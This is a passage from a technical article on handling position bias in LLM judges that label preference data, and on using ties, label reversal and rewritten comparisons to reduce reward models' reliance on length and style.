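$$\frac{1-f}{2} > (1-f)^2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad f > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The calculation assumes that new pairs cost nothing beyond the judgment, that the developer knows $f$, that a second look never changes a verdict based on content, and that preferences are nearly even. When preferences are less even, showing both orders can be better even with $f$ = 0.3. This happens above about $p$ = 0.83, and at $p$ = 0.9 a random-order label is worth only 0.26 of a clean one. Random order also limits the margin a reward model can learn. If content favors one response in every pair of some kind, the labels favor it only 85% of the time at $f$ = 0.3, so the best margin is log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73.

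The least realistic assumption is that position determines the choice in the same share of close and clear pairs. If the judge instead adds a fixed bonus to the first response and picks whichever scores higher, position changes the choice only when the pair is close. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that with balanced orders, a constant bonus on the log-odds scale multiplies the measured effect of quality by about $1-D^2$ when the responses are nearly equal. In their data, the drop for 15 language-model judges closely followed that formula. With $D$ = 0.3, the factor is 0.91, compared with 0.7 in the worked example, though both judges would pick the first of two equal responses 65% of the time.

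If the judge's opinion of a pair stays the same on the second look, the values per judgment become

$$\text{one order: } (1-D^2)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{both orders: } \frac{(1-D)(1+D)^2}{2}$$

or 0.83 and 0.59 at $D$ = 0.3. Both are higher than before, but one order still wins, and the ranking again reverses when $D$ passes one half. A judge with fresh random errors on each call would be different, since the second judgment would then add information about content. Both orders would come out slightly ahead, at 0.91 to 0.83.

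A developer who shows each pair in a single order can learn more from the verdicts by recording which response came first. If the judge favors the first slot, a verdict for the second response must have come from content, while a verdict for the first may not have. In the worked example, using this record raises the value of a judgment from 0.49 to $(1-f)/(1+f)$ = 0.54. That expression exceeds $(1-f)/2$ at every $f$ below 1, so there is no reason to judge twice if fresh pairs are plentiful. To use the record in training, the developer could add a constant for the first slot to the margin, then drop the constant after training. Liu, Liu and colleagues similarly use a separate constant for each judge when they rank models. On four datasets with 65,208 judgments in total, the constant reduced the error on held-out verdicts, measured by log loss, by 14% to 23%.

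### How often the verdict changes

Some recent judges change their verdict in about 30% of cases when the responses are swapped. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertisements, eight language models did so in 31.4% of cases on average, and the most consistent in 24.4%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

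In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older open-weight models judge 194 prompts, with six pairs per prompt shown in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. The models picked the first response 77.8% of the time, and 55.4% of the pairs got a different winner after the swap. A pair with the same winner in both orders gives each position one win, so if every reversal had favored the first position, the first response would have won 55.4% + 44.6%/2 = 77.7% of the judgments. The observed rate is almost identical, so nearly all the reversals favored the first response.

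Random errors alone can't explain a reversal rate above 50%. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability $p$, independently each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. The table applies the worked example's formulas to each judge, assuming that every reversal was due to position.

| Judge | Verdict reversed | One random order, per judgment | Both orders, per judgment |
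|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The choice between judging once and judging twice hardly matters for Yi and Llama. For Gemma, judging twice is more than twice as efficient, but even then a judgment is worth about a tenth of a clean label, and using a different judge would be better.

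Some judges prefer the second response. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent results on pairs of summaries, of which 794 favored the second slot and one favored the first. The direction can also depend on the task. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Among GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent judgments, 97% favored the first text in the readability task, but only 3% did in the essay task. A constant for the first slot therefore has to be estimated separately for each judge and task, while randomizing the order works without knowing the direction.

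Soumik reports a much lower position bias, at most 0.04 in all five judges, but that test used two identical responses and allowed a tie, so a judge that recognizes identical texts will score close to zero. On ordinary pairs, when Soumik swapped the order and counted disagreements as ties, Claude Sonnet 4 tied in 32.8% of cases. A prompt that asked for reasoning and scores on five criteria reduced this to 12.5%. A better prompt may thus save more labels than any rule for handling disagreement.

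### Dropping inconsistent verdicts

The simplest rule is to drop every pair whose verdict changes when the order is reversed. The main drawback is that the remaining pairs are not a random sample. Brocai and Becker sorted pairs by how far apart human raters placed the two texts. On readability, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 9% and 46%. Filtering with Gemma's verdicts would turn a dataset with equal numbers of these close and distant pairs into one with about five distant pairs for every close one.

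Brocai and Becker argue that this is not a serious flaw in a judge, because a reversal on a close pair amounts to a tie, and ties between neighbors do little harm to a ranking of many texts. Across their 12 combinations of judge and task, consistency on distant pairs predicted how well the judge's ranking matched the human one, while consistency on close pairs hardly did. But a reward model trained on a preference dataset needs close pairs to learn fine distinctions, and this filter removes those first. The remaining pairs also make people's preferences look more decisive than they are. In the model where position settles the close calls, filtering inflates small quality differences by a factor of $1+D$, or 1.3 in the example.

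Awuni and colleagues measured whether judges favor responses from their own model family, and their estimate depended on how they treated reversed pairs. The advantage was 0.067 when reversed pairs counted as half a win for each side, and 0.211 among consistent pairs alone. If all the judges had reversed equally often, leaving out the reversed pairs would have raised the estimate to about 0.15, because those pairs contribute zero. The rest of the increase came from a change in which pairs and judges the sample contained, and Awuni and colleagues don't treat 0.211 as a corrected value. Their result also shows that the half-win rule can hide a real preference, since any preference on a reversed pair disappears from the total.

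A finer filter drops part of the evidence but keeps the pair. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) had a model compare two programs on a list of criteria, such as correctness and visual appeal, and discarded any verdict that changed when the order was reversed. A final judgment then used the remaining verdicts. The paper reports that the filter removed 25,464 of the original 75,177 verdicts, or 34%, but also that 55,511 remained, which would mean it removed only 19,666, or 26%.

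Before filtering, the first program won 44.4% of the verdicts and the second won 31.5%. Afterwards, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%. If the total of 55,511 is right, the filter removed about a third of the verdicts for the first program and nearly half of the ties, but fewer than 2% of the verdicts for the second. Verdicts against the favored slot almost always stayed the same when the order was reversed, which supports recording the slot when the budget allows only one order. Accuracy at predicting human preferences rose from 63.6% to 64.6% on 3,785 examples, a small gain for a second round of judgments.

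### Ties, averages and further judgments

Recording a tie keeps the pair and trains the reward model towards a margin of zero. That is correct if the responses are equally good, but wrong if position bias hid a difference in quality. In the running example, dropping the 3,000 ties raises the length bonus, while recording them keeps it at 0.41 because each tie counts half for the longer response and half for the shorter.

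Soumik's results depend on whether the benchmark contains real ties. On MT-Bench, where people had compared chatbot answers and could call them equal, recording a tie when a judge's verdicts differed between the two orders raised agreement with people for all five judges. The gains were 0.7 to 4.7 points, and only the largest was statistically significant. On LLMBar, where one response is always clearly better, a judge that was right in one order and wrong in the other got no credit for the tie, and the rule lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. (Soumik's text gives a range of 3 to 13 points, which doesn't match the results table.)

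Averaging a judge's probabilities across both orders keeps information that its verdicts discard. Suppose a judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The verdicts disagree, but the average is 65% for A. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two approaches with Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Combining the final verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench, with half a point for a tie. Averaging the probabilities before picking a winner gave 73.1%. Because breaking a tie correctly adds only half a point, the gain of 16.4 percentage points implies that averaging picked the right response in roughly two-thirds or more of the pairs where the verdicts had canceled out. Dropping those pairs or marking them as ties would have lost a real preference.

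Picking a winner still overstates the certainty of the judgment. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that picking a winner produced a higher squared error than combining the verdicts, while keeping the average as a number produced the lowest. A developer can train on that number, treating it like a split vote among annotators. For the 65% above, the best margin is then log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62.

Averaging probabilities over both orders removes the direction of the bias but can still reduce the judge's measured sensitivity to quality. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that after averaging, Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity was only 54% of its position-adjusted value, while the median over 15 judges was 93%. If position adds a constant to the log-odds, averaging the log-odds should avoid this loss because the constant cancels. In the example, the log-odds of 2.20 and −0.41 average to a margin of 0.90, compared with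 0.62 from averaging the probabilities. This method requires access to the judge's probabilities, and those very close to 0 or 1 can dominate the average.

Some judges give a graded verdict instead of a probability. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes "A much better" as +2, "A slightly better" as +1, a tie as 0, and the corresponding verdicts for B as −2 and −1, where A and B are the slots. If $v_1$ is the verdict in the original order and $v_2$ the verdict in the reverse order, the preference for the response that started in slot A is $(v_1 - v_2)/2$ and the slot bias is $(v_1 + v_2)/2$. A judge that answers +2 and then 0 has a preference of 1 and a slot bias of 1. Without the grades, these verdicts would be recorded as a win and a tie, which would not show how strong the position effect was.

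The correction helps most when the bias is strong. In *LCES* (2025), where language models graded essays by comparing them in pairs, Mistral 7B changed 51.4% of its verdicts on one dataset when the order was reversed. Correcting for position raised its agreement with human grades from 0.510 to 0.536. For GPT-4o-mini, the correction slightly lowered agreement on both datasets.

Asking the same judge again in the same order is a poor way to settle a disagreement. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes position bias from inconsistency between repeated runs with identical inputs, and repetition reduces only the inconsistency. A judge that follows position will pick the same slot on the third call, so the order used in that call decides the winner. A majority vote over five calls in random orders has the same weakness, because the response shown in the favored slot in at least three of them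 wins. An extra judgment is more useful if it comes from a different judge or a better prompt.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) compared repeating and reordering with the same number of calls, though it reordered the possible scores in a grading prompt instead of the responses. Averaging ten calls in balanced orders matched human grades significantly better than averaging ten calls in one fixed order in 8 of 12 tests, and never significantly worse. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. For the models that benefited, three calls gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) also combines repeating and reordering when it evaluates models, using five rankings per question with a new random order each time.

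### Training a judge on both orders

A model that reads both responses together can learn position bias from its own training data. If the second response wins 55% of the training pairs, the model can beat chance on them by always picking the second. Order augmentation removes that cue by adding a copy of each pair with the responses swapped and the answer updated, so that "Response 1 is better" becomes "Response 2 is better".

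Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to explain and then state which of two responses was better. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench with order augmentation and 86.8% without it. The gain came mostly from the Chat-Hard category, which rose from 76.1% to 82.2%, while the Chat and Reasoning scores fell by about a point. These accuracy figures don't measure how often the trained model's choice still changed after a swap. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which needs no protection against position bias, scored 91.5% after training on the same preference pairs.

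### Order effects in people

Response order may also affect human annotators, but the effect is harder to measure. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favor what they read last. Separate helpfulness ratings show a similar gap, 39.3% to 33.9%, which suggests the second responses were somewhat better. But annotators also saw both responses when they gave those ratings, so a recency effect could have affected both results. Even if position caused the whole gap, $D$ would be only about −0.07, far smaller than for most of the language models above.

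*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot answers in several languages, gives a similar impression. It repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. At a reversal rate of 10%, the worked example's formulas give 0.81 per judgment when each pair is shown once in a random order and 0.45 when it is shown in both orders, so paying people to judge every pair twice is hard to justify.

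The true rate could be higher, because people may remember their earlier answers. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) also tested people by adding a reversed copy of each of 15 pairs per instruction. An annotator who recognizes a pair may repeat the earlier answer to stay consistent, which hides the effect of order. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, did not measure human position bias for this reason.

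Randomizing the order avoids the problem because nobody has to see a pair twice. If a coin toss decides the order, the first response should win half the time regardless of quality, and any departure from that is position bias. Detecting a $D$ of −0.07 at two standard errors takes about 900 judgments. HelpSteer2-Preference already collects three to five judgments per task from different people. Showing half of those people the reverse order would require no extra judgments, and most of the bias would cancel within each task.

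## Reversing labels and adding missing comparisons

Reversing a label means swapping the chosen and rejected responses. This can correct a labeling mistake, but reversing a correct label to offset a bias elsewhere in the data makes that label wrong. When the data contain too few counterexamples to the bias, a developer can write new comparisons instead.

### What a reversed label does to training

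The loss of a pair with margin $m$ is $\ell = -\log \sigma(m)$, and its slope with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$. Exchanging the two responses changes the sign of the margin, so the loss becomes $\tilde\ell = -\log \sigma(-m)$, with slope $\sigma(m)$. The second slope divided by the first is $-\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m)$, which equals $-e^{m}$. Both losses depend on the model's parameters only through the margin, so the same factor applies to the whole gradient:

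$$\nabla \tilde\ell = -e^{m}\,\nabla \ell$$

Wang and colleagues derived this identity because some patterning weights were negative, 5.3% of them with the three-loss target and 18.1% with the fifteen-loss target. Applied directly, a weight of −1 multiplies a pair's gradient by −1 at every margin. Instead, they reversed those pairs' labels and kept the size of the weight, which introduces the extra factor $e^{m}$. In the table, a positive slope means training lowers the margin.

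| Margin before reversal | Slope with original label | Slope with a weight of −1 | Slope with reversed label | Factor $-e^{m}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.14 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −7.39 |

A reversed label pushes the margin down hardest when the model is confident in the original label, and the push weakens as the model shifts towards the new one. With a negative weight, the push grows as the margin falls. The loss is then $\log \sigma(m)$, which has no lower bound, so training could lower the margin indefinitely. That is a good reason to reverse labels instead, but it meant the retrained model didn't get quite the weights that patterning had calculated. Wang and colleagues call the substitution a heuristic.

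The mismatch was probably modest, because early in training most margins are near zero, where the two treatments agree. The negative weights were probably also small. If the weights followed a normal distribution with the reported mean and spread, the average negative weight would be about −0.23 for the three-loss target and −0.50 for the fifteen-loss target.

### Correcting a label and planting a false one

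Suppose that 500 of the 6,000 wins by longer responses in the running example are mistakes and all other labels are right. If a developer can find and reverse the mistakes, the data will contain 5,500 wins for longer responses, 4,500 for shorter ones and no errors. A developer who can't find them might reverse 1,000 of the 6,000 wins at random. This gives an even split and keeps all 10,000 pairs, whereas filtering to an even split would remove 2,000. But random reversal corrects only about 83 mistakes and makes about 917 correct labels wrong, so the number of wrong labels rises from 500 to about 1,333.

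Reversing labels at random also weakens what the model learns about quality. In the earlier table of 10,000 unbiased labels, filtering to an even split left the quality weight at 1.10. Randomly reversing 500 of the 5,500 labels that favored the longer response instead lowers the weight to about 0.99 and still leaves a length penalty of about 0.22.

Reversing a label reduces the number of errors only if the label is more likely wrong than right, and few detection methods are that accurate. Even among the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues' influence scores ranked as most harmful, reversing every label would correct 47 errors and introduce 38. Patterning doesn't estimate whether a label is wrong, so it labeled short refusals as better than full answers in some pairs.

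### One pair with both labels

A dataset can also contain the same pair twice, once with each response marked as chosen. The average loss of the two copies is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \frac{d\ell_{\text{tie}}}{dm} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\frac{m}{2}$$

The loss has zero slope only at a margin of zero, where it equals log 2 = 0.693. At a margin of 2 or −2, the loss is 1.127 and its slope has size 0.38, so training pushes the margin back towards zero.

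The two copies therefore erase the preference, even when one response is better. For the question about Australia's capital, adding a reversed copy would teach the reward model that "Canberra" and a paragraph praising Sydney are equally good answers. A developer who added reversed copies of all 10,000 pairs in the running example would remove the length bonus along with all of the labels' information about quality.

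If two responses are equally good, the correct margin between them is zero, and any other margin must come from something besides quality. Training on the tie with both labels therefore reduces the model's reliance on whatever spurious features distinguish the responses. Choosing one label per tie by coin toss gives the same expected gradient. Using both labels is probably safer for a network that memorizes its training pairs, since it can't fit two opposite labels by memorizing.

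### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues call this tie training. The responses in a tie don't differ in quality, so length can't correlate with quality, and balanced labels add nothing to the average difference in length. Ties therefore don't lead the model to rely on length in either of the two ways it otherwise could. They only penalize that reliance. By contrast, the method in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels the average difference in style but leaves style's correlation with quality in place, and it depends on keeping the model close to its starting point.

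The next table again uses the model whose only input is which response is longer. It shows the length bonus after adding to the running example either ties between responses of unequal length or pairs in which the shorter response was better.

| Pairs added | Bonus with ties | Bonus with counterexample pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.31 | −0.15 |
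| 10,000 | 0.20 | −0.85 |

Each counterexample pair lowers the bonus more than a tie does, but a developer has to know when to stop adding them. Ties with a large contrast are more efficient. If the bonus grows in proportion to the gap in length, 1,000 ties with three times the usual gap lower it to 0.21, compared with 0.37 for ties with the usual gap. Ties also help where weighting can't, as with the 300 very unequal pairs that the longer response always won. Adding 100 ties with the same contrast to those pairs gives a finite bonus of log(350/50) = 1.95.

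The hotel experiment shows the effect of contrast in a language model. According to *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a model trained with 30% ties chose the better hotel this often:

| Training data | Details track quality | Details unrelated to quality | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% ties with little contrast | 91% | 82% | 77% |
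| 30% ties with large contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data to the ordinary pairs, but their results differed by ten points under the reversed pattern, so the effect did not depend only on the amount of added data. The model apparently still relied somewhat on the irrelevant details, since a model that ignored them should score about the same on all three tests. In the small neural network, accuracy under the reversed pattern rose from about 25% to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs, a quarter of them ties.

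Unlike constructed counterexamples, ties also don't require the developer to name the spurious feature. A varied set of ties reduces the weight of any feature that differs between the tied responses, including features nobody has thought of. The post also argues against replacing ties with very slight preferences, because deciding which of two nearly equal responses is better takes more work and is the kind of judgment that length or polish can sway.

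In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, however, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that training on tied pairs with ordinary DPO worsened performance on translation and summarization. They avoided this decline by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with versions that treat a tie as a third possible outcome. The hotel test with the original pattern showed no such decline, so the effect may depend on the task or on how nearly equal the tied responses are.

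### Choosing which ties to use

A tie whose margin is already zero has no gradient, so training on it changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, Moya and colleagues use this fact to pick the most useful ties from a pool:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Copy the preferred response from some of those pairs and change only its spurious features. In the hotel task, a program replaces seven fields, such as lobby size and building age, and keeps price, distance and rating.
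3. Score every tie with the trained model and keep the highest-scoring ones.
4. Train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

The more exact score is the tie's influence on $E$, the average squared part of the margin that comes from spurious features:

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\,\big\langle \nabla E,\; K^{-1} d_j \big\rangle$$

Here $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, $m_j$ is the margin on the tie, $d_j$ is the difference in spurious features between the tie's two responses, and $K$ is the curvature of the training loss after the quality weights have readjusted. The hyperbolic tangent gives the strength of the push. The bracket shows whether the push reduces overall reliance on the spurious features, since some ties increase it.

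Computing a tie's influence requires gradients and an estimate of curvature. Scoring ties by the size of the margin, $|m_j|$, takes less computation because it only requires running the trained model and its reference model on each tie. Moya and colleagues prove that if the differences $d_j$ follow a suitable bell curve, a tie's expected influence is proportional to $m_j \tanh(m_j/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 12 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.5.

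They tested both scores with the spurious pattern reversed and compared them with random selection. The last column shows how many randomly selected ties it took to match the accuracy reached with the largest-margin ties.

| Model and task | Ordinary pairs | Ties chosen by margin | Random ties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1,000 | 100 | about 300 |
| Small neural network | 5,000 | 500 | more than 1,500 |
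| Llama 1B, hotels | 5,000 | 300 | more than 750 |
| Llama 1B, emojis | 5,000 | 500 | more than 750 |

With 500 ties, selecting them by margin gave 92.1% accuracy on the hotel task, compared with 74.6% for selecting them at random. On a task where the safer response usually had more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. Selecting by influence did about as well as margin on hotels and worse on emojis, so the extra computation it requires did not improve accuracy on either task.

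Accuracy under a reversed pattern can also rise because the model has begun to penalize the feature, so Moya and colleagues tested the linear model with features that carried no information about quality. Accuracy was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 ties chosen by margin, which suggests that the model did rely less on the features. Where the pattern still held, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2% with the full pool of 500 ties.

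Selection saves training time but not the work of making ties, because the developer needs the whole pool before scoring it. It may also be risky outside such controlled tasks, because a large margin can mean either that the model relies heavily on a spurious feature or that the two responses are not equally good. If a rewrite accidentally dropped a key fact, for example, the model might rightly give the pair a large margin, and selection would rank that false tie near the top.

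### Rewriting answers to the same length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, built new comparisons from 50,000 pairs in which the longer response had won. They used GPT-4o-mini to write variants that either kept a response's meaning but matched the length of the other response in the pair, or kept its length but made the content worse.

Suppose a 3-billion-parameter reward model scores a 200-word answer A above an 80-word answer B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to about 80 words. If the reward model now scores B higher, Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that A had won by its length, and they add a pair in which B beats the shortened A. They count an original pair as biased when more than half of its variants reverse the ranking, and 47% of the original pairs met this criterion. They also add pairs in which an original answer beats a version of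 the same length with worse content.

The labels are the weak point because Kim and colleagues discarded the original ones and used the reward model, a small model that may judge content poorly, to choose between B and the shortened A. If the cut removed something useful, B may deserve to win, but that wouldn't show whether length had decided the first comparison. The two responses in a training pair also have roughly equal lengths, so the data don't encourage the model to reward length, but they don't directly teach it that length doesn't matter either.

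The table compares reward models, and then the policies trained against them with PPO. The second column covers Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response. Win rates are against Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Correct when the shorter response won | Policy's win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.6% | 24.9% | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
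| Ordinary, then trained on the new pairs | 50.6% | 49.3% | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |
| Two-part reward for length | 49.6% | 46.3% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |

Based on these results alone, the model could have lost its preference for length and learned nothing in its place. Kim and colleagues interpret the increase from 24.9% to 49.3% as robustness to length, but random guessing would score 50% in both of the first two columns. Accuracy on the Chat part of RewardBench also fell from 71.8% to 49.1%.

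The policy results suggest otherwise. The policy trained on the new reward wrote answers about half as long and still won more often, even before adjusting for length. The two-part reward scored similarly on the reward-model benchmarks but produced a far worse policy, so those benchmarks evidently don't measure whatever made the difference.

### Adding the feature to the worse response

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, avoid one of these problems by starting from a pair whose label they trust. They leave the chosen response unchanged and have GPT-4o add a spurious feature to the rejected one. If the rewrite also makes the rejected response slightly worse, the label is still correct, whereas the same error in a pair labelled as a tie would make the label wrong.

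They first looked for features that a reward model seemed to favour against human judgment. They found six for RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, polished language, restating the user's question and an assertive tone. For each feature, they drew 500 pairs from the Skywork data. After each rewrite, a second GPT-4o call checked that the chosen response was still better and that only the rejected one had the feature. This left 811 pairs for FsfairX, 775 for RM-Mistral and 528 for a small Skywork model.

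He and colleagues mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones and trained each reward model further. As a control, they trained each model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability. Each cell gives accuracy before further training, after training on the control data, and after training on the targeted data.

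| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX 8B | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 62.6, 65.1, 70.4 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 69.0, 70.1, 74.5 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 75.8, 76.4, 76.6 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

Ordinary data alone, used as the control, produced 60% of the gain on RewardHackBench for FsfairX and 71% for RM-Mistral. The targeted pairs helped more on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 5.3 and 4.4 points beyond the control for these two models. The Skywork model, which started with the least bias, gained less than half a point from them on either test and scored 1.2 points below the control on JudgeBench. In RewardHackBench's style category, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary data for any of the three models, even though the method is aimed at style.

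Still, a few hundred well-aimed pairs moved two of the models by several points, while Kim and colleagues used more than 400,000.

### What one usable pair costs

| | Length rewrites (Kim and colleagues) | Targeted pairs for RM-Mistral (He and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites generated | about 945,000 | 3,000 |
| Check | small text classifier | second GPT-4o call |
| Share the check removed | under 1% | 74%, including a length limit |
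| Pairs used for training | 412,286 | 775 |
| Rewrites per training pair | 2.3 | 3.9 |

He and colleagues needed nearly eight GPT-4o calls, including those for checking, for each pair they kept. Kim and colleagues' check passed over 99% of rewrites, but they later dropped about half of the remaining variants, mostly because the reward model's judgment hadn't changed. The two checks test different things, so their rejection rates aren't directly comparable. But Kim and colleagues' check may be lenient, since the rewrites came from a small 2024 model.

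A strict check can also miss problems when the same model writes and checks the responses. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt gives a model's expected accuracy as about 70%, varying by two points between runs. To add "quantified uncertainty", the rewrite attaches a confidence level of 80–90%, which has no basis in the prompt. A reward model that learns to reject that answer might learn to penalize invented numbers, or it might penalize any statement of uncertainty. The label is correct in both cases, so checking which response is better wouldn't catch the problem.

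Removing a feature seems to be harder than adding one. GPT-5-mini made the edits and graded them out of 10. When it wasn't shown where the feature appeared, additions averaged 9.4 and removals 8.0. Showing it the relevant phrases and excluding cases where the feature didn't clearly separate the two responses raised the average for removals to 9.3.

For some features, a developer doesn't need a language model. A program made the emoji ties in *Selective Tie Learning* by deleting every emoji it had inserted, which restored the original text exactly. A similar program could strip bold type from a response with almost no compute. But no program can halve the length of an answer and guarantee that its content stays the same.
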